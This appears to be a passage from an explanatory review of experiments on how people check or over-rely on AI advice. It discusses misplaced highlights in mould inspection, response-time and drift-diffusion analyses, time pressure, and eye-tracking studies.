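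### Did people overlook the fault or look at it and pass the mould anyway?

A participant may answer "okay" because she never looked at the fault, because she looked at it without noticing it, or because she noticed it and decided that it didn't count. The published averages show that at least some participants who made this error had looked at the fault.

In Experiment 2, participants did not fixate the fault in 46.4% of the trials with a misplaced highlight, but they answered "okay" in 54.1%. So in at least 7.7% of these trials, they fixated the fault and still passed the mould.

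| Misplaced highlights, share of all trials | Answered "okay" (wrong) | Answered "faulty" (right) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault fixated | At least 7.7% | At most 45.9% | 53.6% |
| Fault not fixated | At most 46.4% | 0% or more | 46.4% |
| Total | 54.1% | 45.9% | 100% |

The true share is higher than 7.7 points if participants sometimes answered "faulty" without fixating the fault. For example, if this happened in 5% of trials, only 41.4% could be errors without a fixation, so 12.7% would be errors despite a fixation. Müller and colleagues report that participants gave such answers, but only in a minority of trials.

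The calculation assumes that the error rate and the fixation rate come from the same trials and participants. It also relies on the researchers' definition of a fixation on the fault, which was any fixation within a square of 100 by 100 pixels around it. The fault itself measured only about 20 by 20 pixels. The square was almost as wide as three bars, so someone looking at the neighbouring bar could count as having fixated the fault without seeing it.

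People can also notice a fault without looking straight at it, so a trial with no fixation on the fault may still have included a check. When the highlight was correct, participants did not fixate the fault in 6.1% of trials but made errors in only 1.9%, so in at least 4.2% of trials they gave the right answer without a recorded fixation on the fault. They may have accepted the AI's word uncritically in some of these trials and seen the fault out of the corner of the eye in others.

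The misplaced highlight does not account for all of the 7.7 points. In the matching trials without a highlight, participants did not fixate the fault in 25.1% of cases and made errors in 29.3%, so at least 4.2 points of the errors occurred despite a fixation. Some fractures were apparently hard to recognise even for someone looking at or very near them. For misses without highlights, at least 12 points of the errors occurred despite a fixation, and the "okay" verdict may have led participants to dismiss what they saw. These figures are only lower limits, so they do not show how much more often participants made errors despite a fixation.

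Comparing the two blocks suggests that most of the additional errors came from shorter searches. The misplaced highlight raised errors by 24.8 percentage points and reduced fixations on the fault by 21.3 points. If most of these errors had come from participants who looked at the fault but followed the highlight anyway, fixations would not have fallen by a comparable amount.

### Rejecting correct advice because its reason is wrong

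Participants who answered "okay" to a misplaced highlight rejected correct advice from the AI. They would have seemed too sceptical of it if researchers had looked only at whether they agreed with the verdict. But the highlight had affected where they searched, so they had complied with the explanation before rejecting the advice it was meant to support. The bank customer did the same when she dismissed a correct fraud warning because the message showed the bank's real address.

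In each block of Experiment 2, the AI called 100 chocolate moulds faulty, and 85 of them were. In the block with highlights, 30 of the 100 boxes were empty, and 15 of those 30 moulds had a fault elsewhere. Finding an empty box therefore reduced the chance of a fault from 85% to 50%, which was a good reason to doubt the AI's verdict but not to assume that the mould had no fault.

After a short further search, a participant could reasonably answer "okay". Suppose she found the box empty, searched half of the other bars and saw no fault. If she was sure to notice any fault in the bars she searched, the chance of a fault in the remaining bars would be one in three. "Okay" would then be the better guess, although it would be wrong whenever the highlight was misplaced. Participants could not calculate this chance because they did not know how often each kind of error occurred. Still, a participant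 could answer wrongly in these trials without having reasoned badly.

Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that an AI can give a right verdict with a wrong explanation. They compare the task with deciding whether a picture shows a dog. If the AI labels the picture "dog" but highlights the grass, people will conclude that the AI or its explanation isn't working properly, not that there is no dog. But people can see a dog immediately, whereas participants had to search for the answer in a mould with 81 bars and may have settled for the evidence that took the least effort to check.

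The red box seemed to indicate that the fault was inside it and that the AI had based its verdict on that area. Participants could check the first claim by looking, and many did, but they had no way to check the second. Those who saw no fault in the box and concluded that the AI was wrong seem to have assumed the second claim was true, since the absence of a fault there is little evidence about the rest of the mould unless the verdict was based on that area.

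### Differences between participants

In both experiments, the time participants spent searching the mould outside the box varied gradually from person to person. A few hardly searched there, a few searched for a long time, and most were in between. The averages therefore do not seem to combine two distinct groups, one that checked only the box and another that always searched the whole mould.

Participants who answered faster in Experiment 2 also made more errors with misplaced highlights (r = −0.55). This fits the idea that fast participants checked the box and then cut their search short. If the fastest participants had blindly accepted the verdict, they would have made the fewest errors. But the correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between participants unexplained, and there was no such correlation in Experiment 1. Müller and colleagues suspect that the mixture of easy and difficult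 faults in that experiment hid it.

The researchers also sorted answers to misplaced highlights by whether the participant had looked at any evidence for them. "Faulty" counted as justified if the participant had looked at the fault, and "okay" if they had looked at the rest of the mould after finding the highlighted box empty. Most participants gave justified answers in most trials. Unjustified answers were more common in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, perhaps because the search was harder, but they were still a minority.

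This standard is low, because a single fixation on any other bar was enough to justify "okay". It can show that few people looked only at the box, but not that the others searched properly. Müller and colleagues write in a conference abstract that participants often checked the highlight but "then failed to search the rest of the image". The full results are less extreme, as most participants did search the rest, but for less time.

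More distinct strategies may appear when the highlight is correct but incomplete. Müller and colleagues mention a related study in which some moulds had several faults and the AI highlighted only some of them. A small group of participants stopped searching once they saw one highlighted fault.

### Was this overreliance?

Müller and colleagues conclude that overreliance was not a problem in their experiments. If participants had trusted the system too much, they should have failed to notice when a highlight was on an intact bar. They would then have responded quickly and made many errors with false alarms but hardly any with misplaced highlights, and none of this happened.

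Participants showed one possible sign of high trust. When the AI correctly called a mould okay, they agreed faster in the block with highlights, even though no box appeared in these trials. They may have taken the absence of a box as further evidence that the mould was intact. But they still searched longer than in most other kinds of trial, so they were not simply accepting the AI's verdict.

If participants had relied more on "okay" verdicts in the block with highlights, they should have missed more faults when those verdicts were wrong. The share of these faults they missed rose from 43.1% to about 51%, but the increase was not statistically significant. With only 15 wrong "okay" verdicts per person in each block, the experiment can't rule out a modest increase in overreliance. Participants looked at the fault just as often in both blocks, which makes a general loss of vigilance less likely.

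The usual definition of overreliance doesn't cover misplaced highlights, because the advice was correct. Whether participants relied too much on the explanation depends on how long they should have searched. Müller and colleagues argue that more checking isn't always better, and that a long search for one faulty chocolate bar among hundreds may not be worthwhile. That argument is reasonable for chocolate bars but would be harder to defend for more serious faults, such as a tumour.

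Misplaced highlights may not be especially harmful. In the block with highlights, participants overlooked 54.1% of the faults when the highlight was misplaced and about 51% when the AI missed the fault and showed no highlight, a difference that was not significant. Misplaced highlights appear so harmful because they are compared with a correct verdict and no highlight, where participants overlooked only 29.3% of the faults.

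This is still the relevant comparison for someone designing such a system. An AI that misplaces a highlight has given the correct verdict, unlike one that misses a fault. Participants overlooked 43.1% of faults when the AI wrongly said "okay", but 29.3% when it gave a correct verdict without a highlight. A misplaced highlight eliminated this improvement. Müller and colleagues point out that showing no highlight may sometimes be better than showing a bad one, especially if the verdict is probably right.

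How often this matters outside the laboratory depends on how often highlights are misplaced and how common faults are. Two thirds of the moulds in the experiments were faulty, far more than in most factories, so participants may have expected to find faults and searched harder. A real AI might also misplace its highlights more or less often than the simulated one. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that factory workers inspecting images of real products with a real AI had a median error rate one fifth as high with heatmaps as without explanations.

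### When people do not look at the original image

In the mould experiments, participants had to find out whether a fault was present. A factory worker may also have to decide whether a visible fault is serious enough to throw the chocolate away, and there may be no objectively right answer. Müller and Knoll studied this kind of decision in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, a 2025 conference poster.

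Participants saw pictures of faulty chocolate bars, rated how severe each fault was and decided whether to keep or discard the chocolate. In half of the trials, a heatmap showed which areas had led an AI to judge the bar faulty. On average, the heatmaps didn't change how much chocolate people discarded, although Müller had expected them to increase it. But with heatmaps, participants discarded more chocolate when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and less when it was smaller but easier to notice.

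The heatmaps had these effects only when participants relied on them completely and did not inspect the original image. Judging the severity of a fault from the heatmap, instead of from the image itself, is much closer to uncritical trust than the behaviour in the mould experiments, where people looked at the highlighted bar and were still misled.

But the heatmaps were not necessarily false. A heatmap can accurately show which areas the AI used and still give a poor impression of how bad the fault looks. Its colours may make a large, faint fault seem more serious, or cover some of the details that make a small fault stand out. In the mould experiments, the researchers used an empty red frame partly because it would not hide the fault.

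It is also uncertain whether looking at the original image protected people from the heatmap's influence. If participants chose when to look, those who did may already have been more careful, or may have looked mainly at pictures they found difficult. Requiring some participants to inspect the original image would test this better. Müller's publication list, which includes work from 2026, gives the study only as a poster, and its abstract reports neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the two mould experiments.

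## What can response times reveal about checking?

Response time alone doesn't show whether someone checked a warning. Suppose two customers receive a message that claims to come from a bank, and the mail program flags it as fraud because of the sender's address. One customer deletes it after two seconds, the other after forty. Two seconds is too short to look up the address on the bank's website, but the first customer may have no account with that bank, so she could reject the message as soon as she saw the bank's name. The second may have spent the forty seconds reading the program's explanation without examining the message.

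People can also check differently when their total response times are similar. In the chocolate experiments, a misplaced highlight did not significantly change people's total time, but they spent less of it searching the rest of the mould.

### Fast answers that were no worse

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), who had also run the Eurovision experiment, set out to compare ways of presenting explanations. Participants spent so little time on the explanations that the researchers instead analysed how time spent related to care.

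The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 cases from a dataset on Portuguese university students. Participants read a table of each student's grades, credits, family background and debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and chose again. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw which data had supposedly counted for or against it, shown as a bar chart, a text or coloured highlights in the table.

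ChatGPT wrote the texts from the numerical weights of the features and added possible reasons of its own. In one text of more than 250 words, it suggested that a stable economy may have helped the student find part-time work. People made their second choice in under five seconds in 44.8% of cases, which is too little time to read a text of that length.

In the groups with texts and bar charts, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation. It told participants to choose the wrong answer, against the AI's suggestion, to prove they were reading. 87% failed this test. Spillner and colleagues first thought almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but fast answers were as accurate as slow ones.

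| Time taken for the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The researchers conclude that people who answered quickly were trying as hard as the others. The first choices support this, because people made them without the AI's help. The final choices are weaker evidence, because someone who accepted every AI prediction without checking it would have been right 73% of the time, about as often as the fastest group. Extra time may still have been useful, since people may have spent it on harder cases and needed it to do as well on them as on easy ones.

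The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case of the set, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. So the test mainly shows that people don't read an explanation closely when it supports what they already think, though some may have read the instruction and been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first.

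If a person has already judged a case herself and the AI agrees with her, accepting its advice quickly is not uncritical trust in the advice. But she still has not checked the explanation, and could form a false idea of why the AI agreed.

### Slow answers that were no better

When the AI contradicted their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

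Compared with seeing only the prediction, people took 1.9 times as long over their second choice with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. The two slowest formats also persuaded people most. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart and 6.5 times as high with a text, though Spillner and colleagues describe these figures as how many times as likely people were to switch. From the statistical model's baseline switching rate of 36%, the odds ratio for texts implies a rate of about 79%, roughly twice as high. That odds ratio is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7. The researchers tested texts and bar charts in a later round with a different AI, which may account for part of the effect.

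The effect of the texts depended on whether people reported previous experience with AI.

| Share of people who switched when the AI contradicted them | AI wrong | AI right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI experience, all formats | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| No AI experience, text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| AI experience, all formats | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| AI experience, text | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 59.0% | 53.0% |

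People without AI experience spent extra time on the texts and then followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. As the researchers suspect, most of that time probably went into reading, which did little to help these participants recognise errors. Experienced people did better with texts, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These comparisons are only descriptive, and some of the groups must have been small.

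People who took longer over their first choice were less likely to give it up, even though slow first choices were no more accurate than fast ones. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to a choice they had thought about at length.

Starting the clock later removes some of the reading time from response times. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only once the whole text was visible. Most kinds of explanation made little difference to response times, but people took much longer after extremely persuasive ones. They did not reject more errors despite the extra time. Those persuasive explanations increased reliance mostly on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

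### Agreeing quickly and disagreeing slowly

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals whether to admit ten fictional patients with cancer and COVID-19 to hospital. For the first five patients, a real prediction model gave a recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, it also showed where the patient stood among earlier patients and which features had contributed to the score.

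| Median time per patient | Agreed with the model | Disagreed with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and score | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Recommendation, score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

The total time people spent on the patients did not differ significantly with and without explanations. Comparing only the totals would not show that, with explanations, people agreed faster and may have disagreed more slowly (the increase from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant).

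Wysocki and colleagues attribute the quick agreement to overreliance on the explanations and take the slow disagreement as a sign that explanations made people reflect. Both readings are possible, but the patients with explanations always came last, so people may have agreed faster because they had practised or lost interest, as the researchers acknowledge. The model made one wrong recommendation without an explanation, which 15 of the 23 professionals followed, and one with an explanation, which 11 followed. This gives little support to the claim of overreliance, but the two errors involved different patients, so the comparison cannot show that explanations helped either.

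It is also unclear whether disagreement with the AI slowed people down or whether longer examination led them to disagree. Spillner and colleagues avoided this problem by recording people's first choice, so whether the AI agreed with them was already settled when they began their second decision.

### A model of choices and times

Choices and response times are more informative together than separately. Boag and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, recommend a family of models that can separate mental processes that ordinary analyses of times and errors mix up. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of evidence.

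A person's decision about an AI's advice can be pictured as a marker that moves up with evidence for the advice and down with evidence against it. The marker starts at a point z. If it reaches the upper boundary, a, the person accepts the advice, and if it reaches 0, she rejects it. The drift, v, is the marker's average velocity, which is positive if the evidence, as she perceives it, favours the advice. Random noise also moves the marker, so she may accept advice even when the evidence is against it.

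*Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* explains the other quantities. Boundaries that are further apart mean a person is more cautious and demands more evidence. A starting point closer to one boundary means she favours that answer from the outset. The model also includes non-decision time, which covers taking in the material and pressing the key.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, the probability of acceptance and the mean decision time are

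P(accept) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

Mean time = (a × P(accept) − z) / v

Suppose that a = 2 and the AI's advice is wrong. A person who starts in the middle (z = 1) and takes in the evidence against the advice (v = −0.5) accepts the advice in 27% of cases. Either of two changes could raise this rate to about 54%. She might start closer to accepting the advice (z = 1.5) and take in the same evidence. Or she might start in the middle, but a false explanation makes the evidence seem to her to slightly favour the advice (v = 0.09).

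| | Neutral | Head start towards the AI | Evidence shifted by the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (z) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Drift (v) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.09 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 27% | 54% | 54% |
| Mean time, all decisions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mean time, acceptances | 0.92 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Mean time, rejections | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The times are in the model's own units and leave out non-decision time. The overall means of 0.82 and 1.00 would be hard to interpret, because a person who needs slightly longer to read the screen could produce the same difference. The full distributions are more useful. When acceptance has a head start, acceptances are much faster than rejections. Nearly all of the quickest decisions are acceptances, but only 27% of the slowest are, as if the head start had worn off. When the explanation has shifted the evidence, acceptances and rejections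 take equally long, and 54% of both fast and slow decisions are acceptances.

Researchers can make this distinction with real data. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, a perception study that did not involve AI, people became more or less willing to report a target. A model in which the drift changed fitted their choices and response times better than one in which the starting point changed. Drift also corresponded almost perfectly to sensitivity in signal detection theory.

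Neither pattern shows directly whether a person checked. The person with the head start leans towards the AI but still takes in evidence, and rejects almost half of the wrong advice. Someone who accepted advice blindly would respond quickly and make the same choice whatever the case contained. A shifted drift could come from someone who read a false argument and believed it, someone who checked only narrowly, or someone who never read the explanation and counted the AI's verdict as more evidence.

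The drift-diffusion model also suits some tasks better than others, because it describes a single, continuous accumulation of evidence. A person who reads a long argument, looks something up and then returns to the argument is doing something more complicated, and her reading time may be many times longer than the differences in the table.

### Models of decisions with AI advice

The clearest applications so far used short tasks and advice without explanations. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) had 24 people decide whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. Wrong advice made people slower and less accurate.

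Strickland and colleagues used a related model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and people choose the first answer to reach its threshold. They found that the advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer and did not itself push people towards the recommended one. People therefore had to take in some information about the aircraft before deciding. This is evidence against blind acceptance, though a very superficial look could have given them that information.

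Advice seems to work differently when the aid is better than the user. According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, which summarises later work with the same model, people then begin to treat the advice as evidence for an answer. They could in principle decide with much less information from the task.

*Automated decision aids*, another air traffic study, found that people who correctly rejected wrong advice took longer than on matching cases without an aid. The health professionals may have been slow to disagree for a similar reason. If advice suppresses evidence for the opposite answer, people need longer to disagree even if they never decide to think harder.

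van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied this kind of model to medical images. In each of two experiments, 46 people saw X-rays with the advice "fractured" or "not fractured" and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other people. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, evidence for disagreeing built up much faster than evidence for agreeing, so people were clearly using the X-rays.

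People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice in the first experiment, and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. In the model, this delay came from higher thresholds, meaning that people needed slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. The effect was small and less consistent in the second experiment.

van Maanen and colleagues also report a much larger head start towards agreeing, which looks like a readiness to accept advice before examining the image. This result is doubtful. In the first experiment, the estimated head start was large when the advice was wrong and almost absent when it was right. In the second, it even favoured disagreeing when the advice was right. But a head start precedes the evidence, so people could not have adjusted it to whether the advice matched an X-ray they had yet to examine. The *illustrative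 guide* calls it circular to let thresholds depend on the stimulus for this reason. The estimates have probably absorbed something that happened while people were looking at the X-ray.

None of these modelling experiments included explanations, so they cannot show whether a false explanation biases people towards an answer before they weigh the evidence or changes how they weigh it.

### What happens when people have less time?

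Researchers can also limit the time people have to respond. People who normally use that time to find errors should then accept more wrong advice, while the limit should make little difference to people who accept advice without checking it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicines to sick aliens using a set of logical rules, with everything they needed on the screen. The AI recommended a medicine and explained the choice by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that supposedly led to it. It recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and another countdown for the whole session, while others had no timers.

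| | No timers | Timers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per puzzle, AI's answer shown at once | 76 s | 41 s |
| Overreliance, AI's answer shown at once | 41% | 59% |
| Average score, AI's answer shown at once | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average score, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The rise in overreliance suggests that people without timers used some of their time to find better answers than the AI's. It doesn't necessarily mean that people under pressure trusted the AI more. In the drift-diffusion model, haste brings the boundaries closer together, so noise affects more decisions. If the neutral person in the example halves the distance between her boundaries, she accepts 38% of wrong advice instead of 27%, even though she has no bias towards the AI. But she also accepts less right advice, 62% instead of 73%. In the experiment, the average score with AI fell by only 0.03, so people probably didn't reject much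 more right advice. They also seem to have relied on the AI more, which was sensible because people without AI did so badly under pressure.

Some of the participants counted as overreliant may have checked the recommendation before accepting it. Swaroop and colleagues included anyone who accepted a second-best medicine, even though it satisfied the rules. A participant could confirm that the recommended medicine worked without looking for a better one. Time pressure would make this narrow check more attractive.

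In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without timers. Time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance (51% and 56%). People who had worked under time pressure stayed fast when they later worked without timers, so their response times reflected habit as well as the current puzzle.

Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who overrelied more answered faster, as we would expect if faster answers meant less checking. But they give correlations of −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without. These could not be statistically significant with so few participants, so at least some of the figures must be wrong. Because everyone who received advice also received an explanation, the experiments don't show whether the explanations made people more vulnerable to time pressure.

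Time pressure can affect people who see an AI's advice without an explanation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues gave people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge a student's data alongside an AI's prediction. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right in only 66.5% of the test cases. Swaroop and colleagues report that people with more time moved further from the AI's prediction and used their own knowledge more.

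Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider it usually reduced reliance. When time runs out, a person who has already answered can keep her own answer, while someone who saw the AI's answer first can readily use that one.

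## What can eye movements reveal about checking?

An eye tracker can show whether a customer who spends forty seconds on a flagged message is reading the mail program's explanation or examining the message itself. It doesn't show what she understood, and researchers have so far had little success predicting from people's gaze whether they will follow wrong advice.

### From eye positions to measures of checking

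An eye tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and software calculates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupils. The person first looks at several known points so that the software can match their eye positions to places on the screen. Some trackers sit below a monitor, while others are built into glasses or a headset, with another camera that films what is in front of the person.

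An eye tracker records gaze positions, often 60 per second. Eyes move across a page in jumps, and people take in detail almost only during the rests between them, called fixations. Software groups neighbouring positions into fixations. Its settings affect how many it finds, so counts from different studies are hard to compare.

Researchers then divide the scene into areas of interest. For the fraud warning, these might be the explanation, the sender's address, the link and the rest of the message. Most measures of checking refer to these areas.

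| Measure | What it could indicate about checking | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixations on an area | The person looked at this piece of evidence | Her eyes passed over it on the way to something else |
| Dwell time (total time on an area) | She examined it thoroughly | The text is long or difficult |
| Transitions between explanation and evidence | She compared the two | They are next to each other on the screen |
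| Larger pupils | She is thinking hard, perhaps about a contradiction | The screen became darker, or she is excited |
| Fewer blinks | She is concentrating | She is reading, which reduces blinking anyway |

The smallest area of the screen that a study can distinguish depends on the tracker's accuracy. Good laboratory trackers are typically accurate to within half a degree to one degree of visual angle. At 60 centimetres from the screen, one degree is about one centimetre, which is enough to identify a paragraph but often not a single line of ordinary text. Webcams are commonly off by several degrees, or several centimetres. They may show whether someone looked at the explanation or at a document on the other side of the screen, but not whether the person read the sentence that contradicts the explanation.

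### Physicians and unsafe advice

The most realistic of these experiments took place in a hospital's simulation suite. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while examining a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked how much fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) the patient should get over the next hour.

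After answering, the physicians saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen and could change their prescription. The AI was fictitious. Its recommendation was safe for four of the patients and a dangerous overdose or underdose for the other two. Four explanations appeared with every recommendation:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
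- the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most;
- the three earlier cases that had influenced the AI most.

Nagendran and colleagues reasoned that if explanations help physicians reject dangerous advice, physicians should look at the explanations more when the advice is unsafe. Physicians did look more at the AI screen as a whole when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, which could be chance, and the researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

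They conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians, but acknowledge that the study was too small to establish this. Attention to the explanations rose by a quarter, and the published confidence intervals are compatible with an increase of between zero and about half.

The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, so something alerted them. To see whether gaze was related to resistance, Nagendran and colleagues calculated how far each physician had moved towards the AI's dose. A physician who first prescribed 100 millilitres of fluid, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 had moved a quarter of the way and scored 0.25. These scores did not clearly correlate with the number of fixations, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. But each physician saw only two unsafe recommendations, so only a strong relationship would have shown up.

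The design also gave the physicians little reason to study the explanations. For any one patient, the explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so a careful reader could not have found a flaw that appeared only with the unsafe dose. The physicians had just chosen a dose themselves, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing the numbers. The experiment therefore shows that physicians can resist dangerous advice without looking much longer at the reasons for it, but not whether reading a revealing explanation would have helped them.

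Gaze was also a poor guide to what the physicians found useful. They rated the three earlier cases as by far the least useful explanation, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet they looked at this explanation more than any other, relative to its size on the screen. This was probably because it contained a lot of text, which took long to read. The explanation they looked at least was mainly a chart.

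Blinking is similarly ambiguous. The physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output and 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor or mannequin. They may have concentrated less on the AI, but people also tend to blink when they shift their gaze, so looking back and forth between a recommendation and four explanations could also have raised the rate. Blink rate did not predict how much the AI influenced a physician either.

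### Do explanations draw attention away from the evidence?

An explanation can affect checking even if people look at the explanation only briefly, because they may feel less need to examine anything else. In the chocolate experiments, people searched the rest of the mould for less time when a box marked the wrong bar.

Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a study of textile fibre production in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making*. Ten people each made 20 maintenance decisions with help from an AI model. Some saw only the model's output and the production data it had used, while the others also saw a saliency map of the data. Those with maps looked less at the production data and trusted the model more. Their decisions were also somewhat closer to an expert's.

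Azadi and colleagues ask whether the people with maps trusted the model too much, since those without maps were more suspicious of it. Looking less at the data could mean that people with maps checked narrowly, or that they checked efficiently because the maps directed them to the data that mattered. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases in which the map was misleading and the unread data showed it. With only ten people in two groups, one unusually careful participant could also account for much of the difference.

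### Does looking at the AI's answer mean relying on it?

If people who rely on an AI look at its answer for longer, a system could use their gaze to detect overreliance while they are still deciding. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with a puzzle. Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a grid of 16 squares to show how it would look from above or below. After they filled in four squares, an AI's suggestion for the whole grid appeared beside their own grid.

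The AI gave no explanations. Its suggestions were perfect for 14 people, had a small error in four of the ten puzzles for 10 people, and were wrong in about half of the squares for 11 people. The analysis covers 347 puzzles by these 35 people. The researchers excluded another five participants who moved so much that the desk-mounted tracker could no longer follow their eyes.

Cao and Huang measured the share of viewing time that people spent on the AI's suggestion and compared it with other signs of reliance.

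| Correlation with the share of gaze on the AI's suggestion | View from above | View from below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between the final answer and the AI's | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "I relied on the AI suggestion" | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| "I trusted the AI suggestion" | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The correlation between gaze and agreement was weak, although the researchers describe it as strong. At a correlation of 0.19, gaze accounted for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. The correlations with trust were not statistically significant.

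Agreement also doesn't prove overreliance, since someone who solves every puzzle herself will agree completely with a perfect AI. A better test is whether gaze differed between people with good and bad AIs. People's answers matched 98% of the squares suggested by the perfect AI and 55% of those suggested by the worst one, but the share of time they spent looking at the suggestions did not differ significantly.

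The participants' own accounts suggest why. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said, in effect, that they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. For these people, looking at the suggestion was part of checking, but someone who copied it square by square would also have looked at it for a long time.

Even when gaze and agreement are correlated, the cause is uncertain. Cao and Huang propose a feedback loop in which looking at the AI's suggestion makes people like it more, so they look at it again and eventually agree. But they also cite research showing that people look longer at an option they are going to choose. People may therefore have looked at the suggestion because they had already decided to accept it.

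### Can gaze predict who will follow wrong advice?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, trained machine-learning models to see what they could infer from eye movements. Each of 54 people judged 12 factual claims as true or false using a text with evidence. Four claims came without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The advice was a brief suggestion, and the researchers created the incorrect version by reversing the recommendation.

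People fixated more often on the claim and the evidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that many of them noticed a conflict and went back to the text. They looked at the text most when they had no advice. Their pupils were also larger then, perhaps because they had to think harder, although a difference in screen brightness without the advice panel may also have contributed.

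The models were about 79% accurate at predicting whether a decision was correct. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that eye movements contain robust information about correctness. But people were right about 79% of the time, so a model that labeled every decision correct, without using any eye-movement data, would have been about as accurate.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a more informative figure. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across all the claims, the seven models that used only eye movements had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62.

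Participants chose between only two answers, so when the advice was wrong, a wrong decision meant they had followed it. Predictions of this overreliance from eye movements had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.61. Adding people's age, experience with AI and general trust in technology did not help (0.49 to 0.58). Eye movements better predicted how much effort people said a decision had taken, with the best model reaching 0.69.

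Overreliance was hard to predict partly because it was rare. People followed wrong advice in only 18% of cases, which averages to fewer than one of the four wrong suggestions each. With wrong advice, they answered correctly 82% of the time, slightly more often than without advice (78%). A task in which wrong advice misled more people might produce clearer differences in gaze.

Sun and colleagues also found that the relationship between eye movements and what people reported depended on the kind of advice, so they recommend that such models take into account whether the advice is correct. This is easy in an experiment, but a system in ordinary use lacks this information, and if it had it, it could correct the advice.

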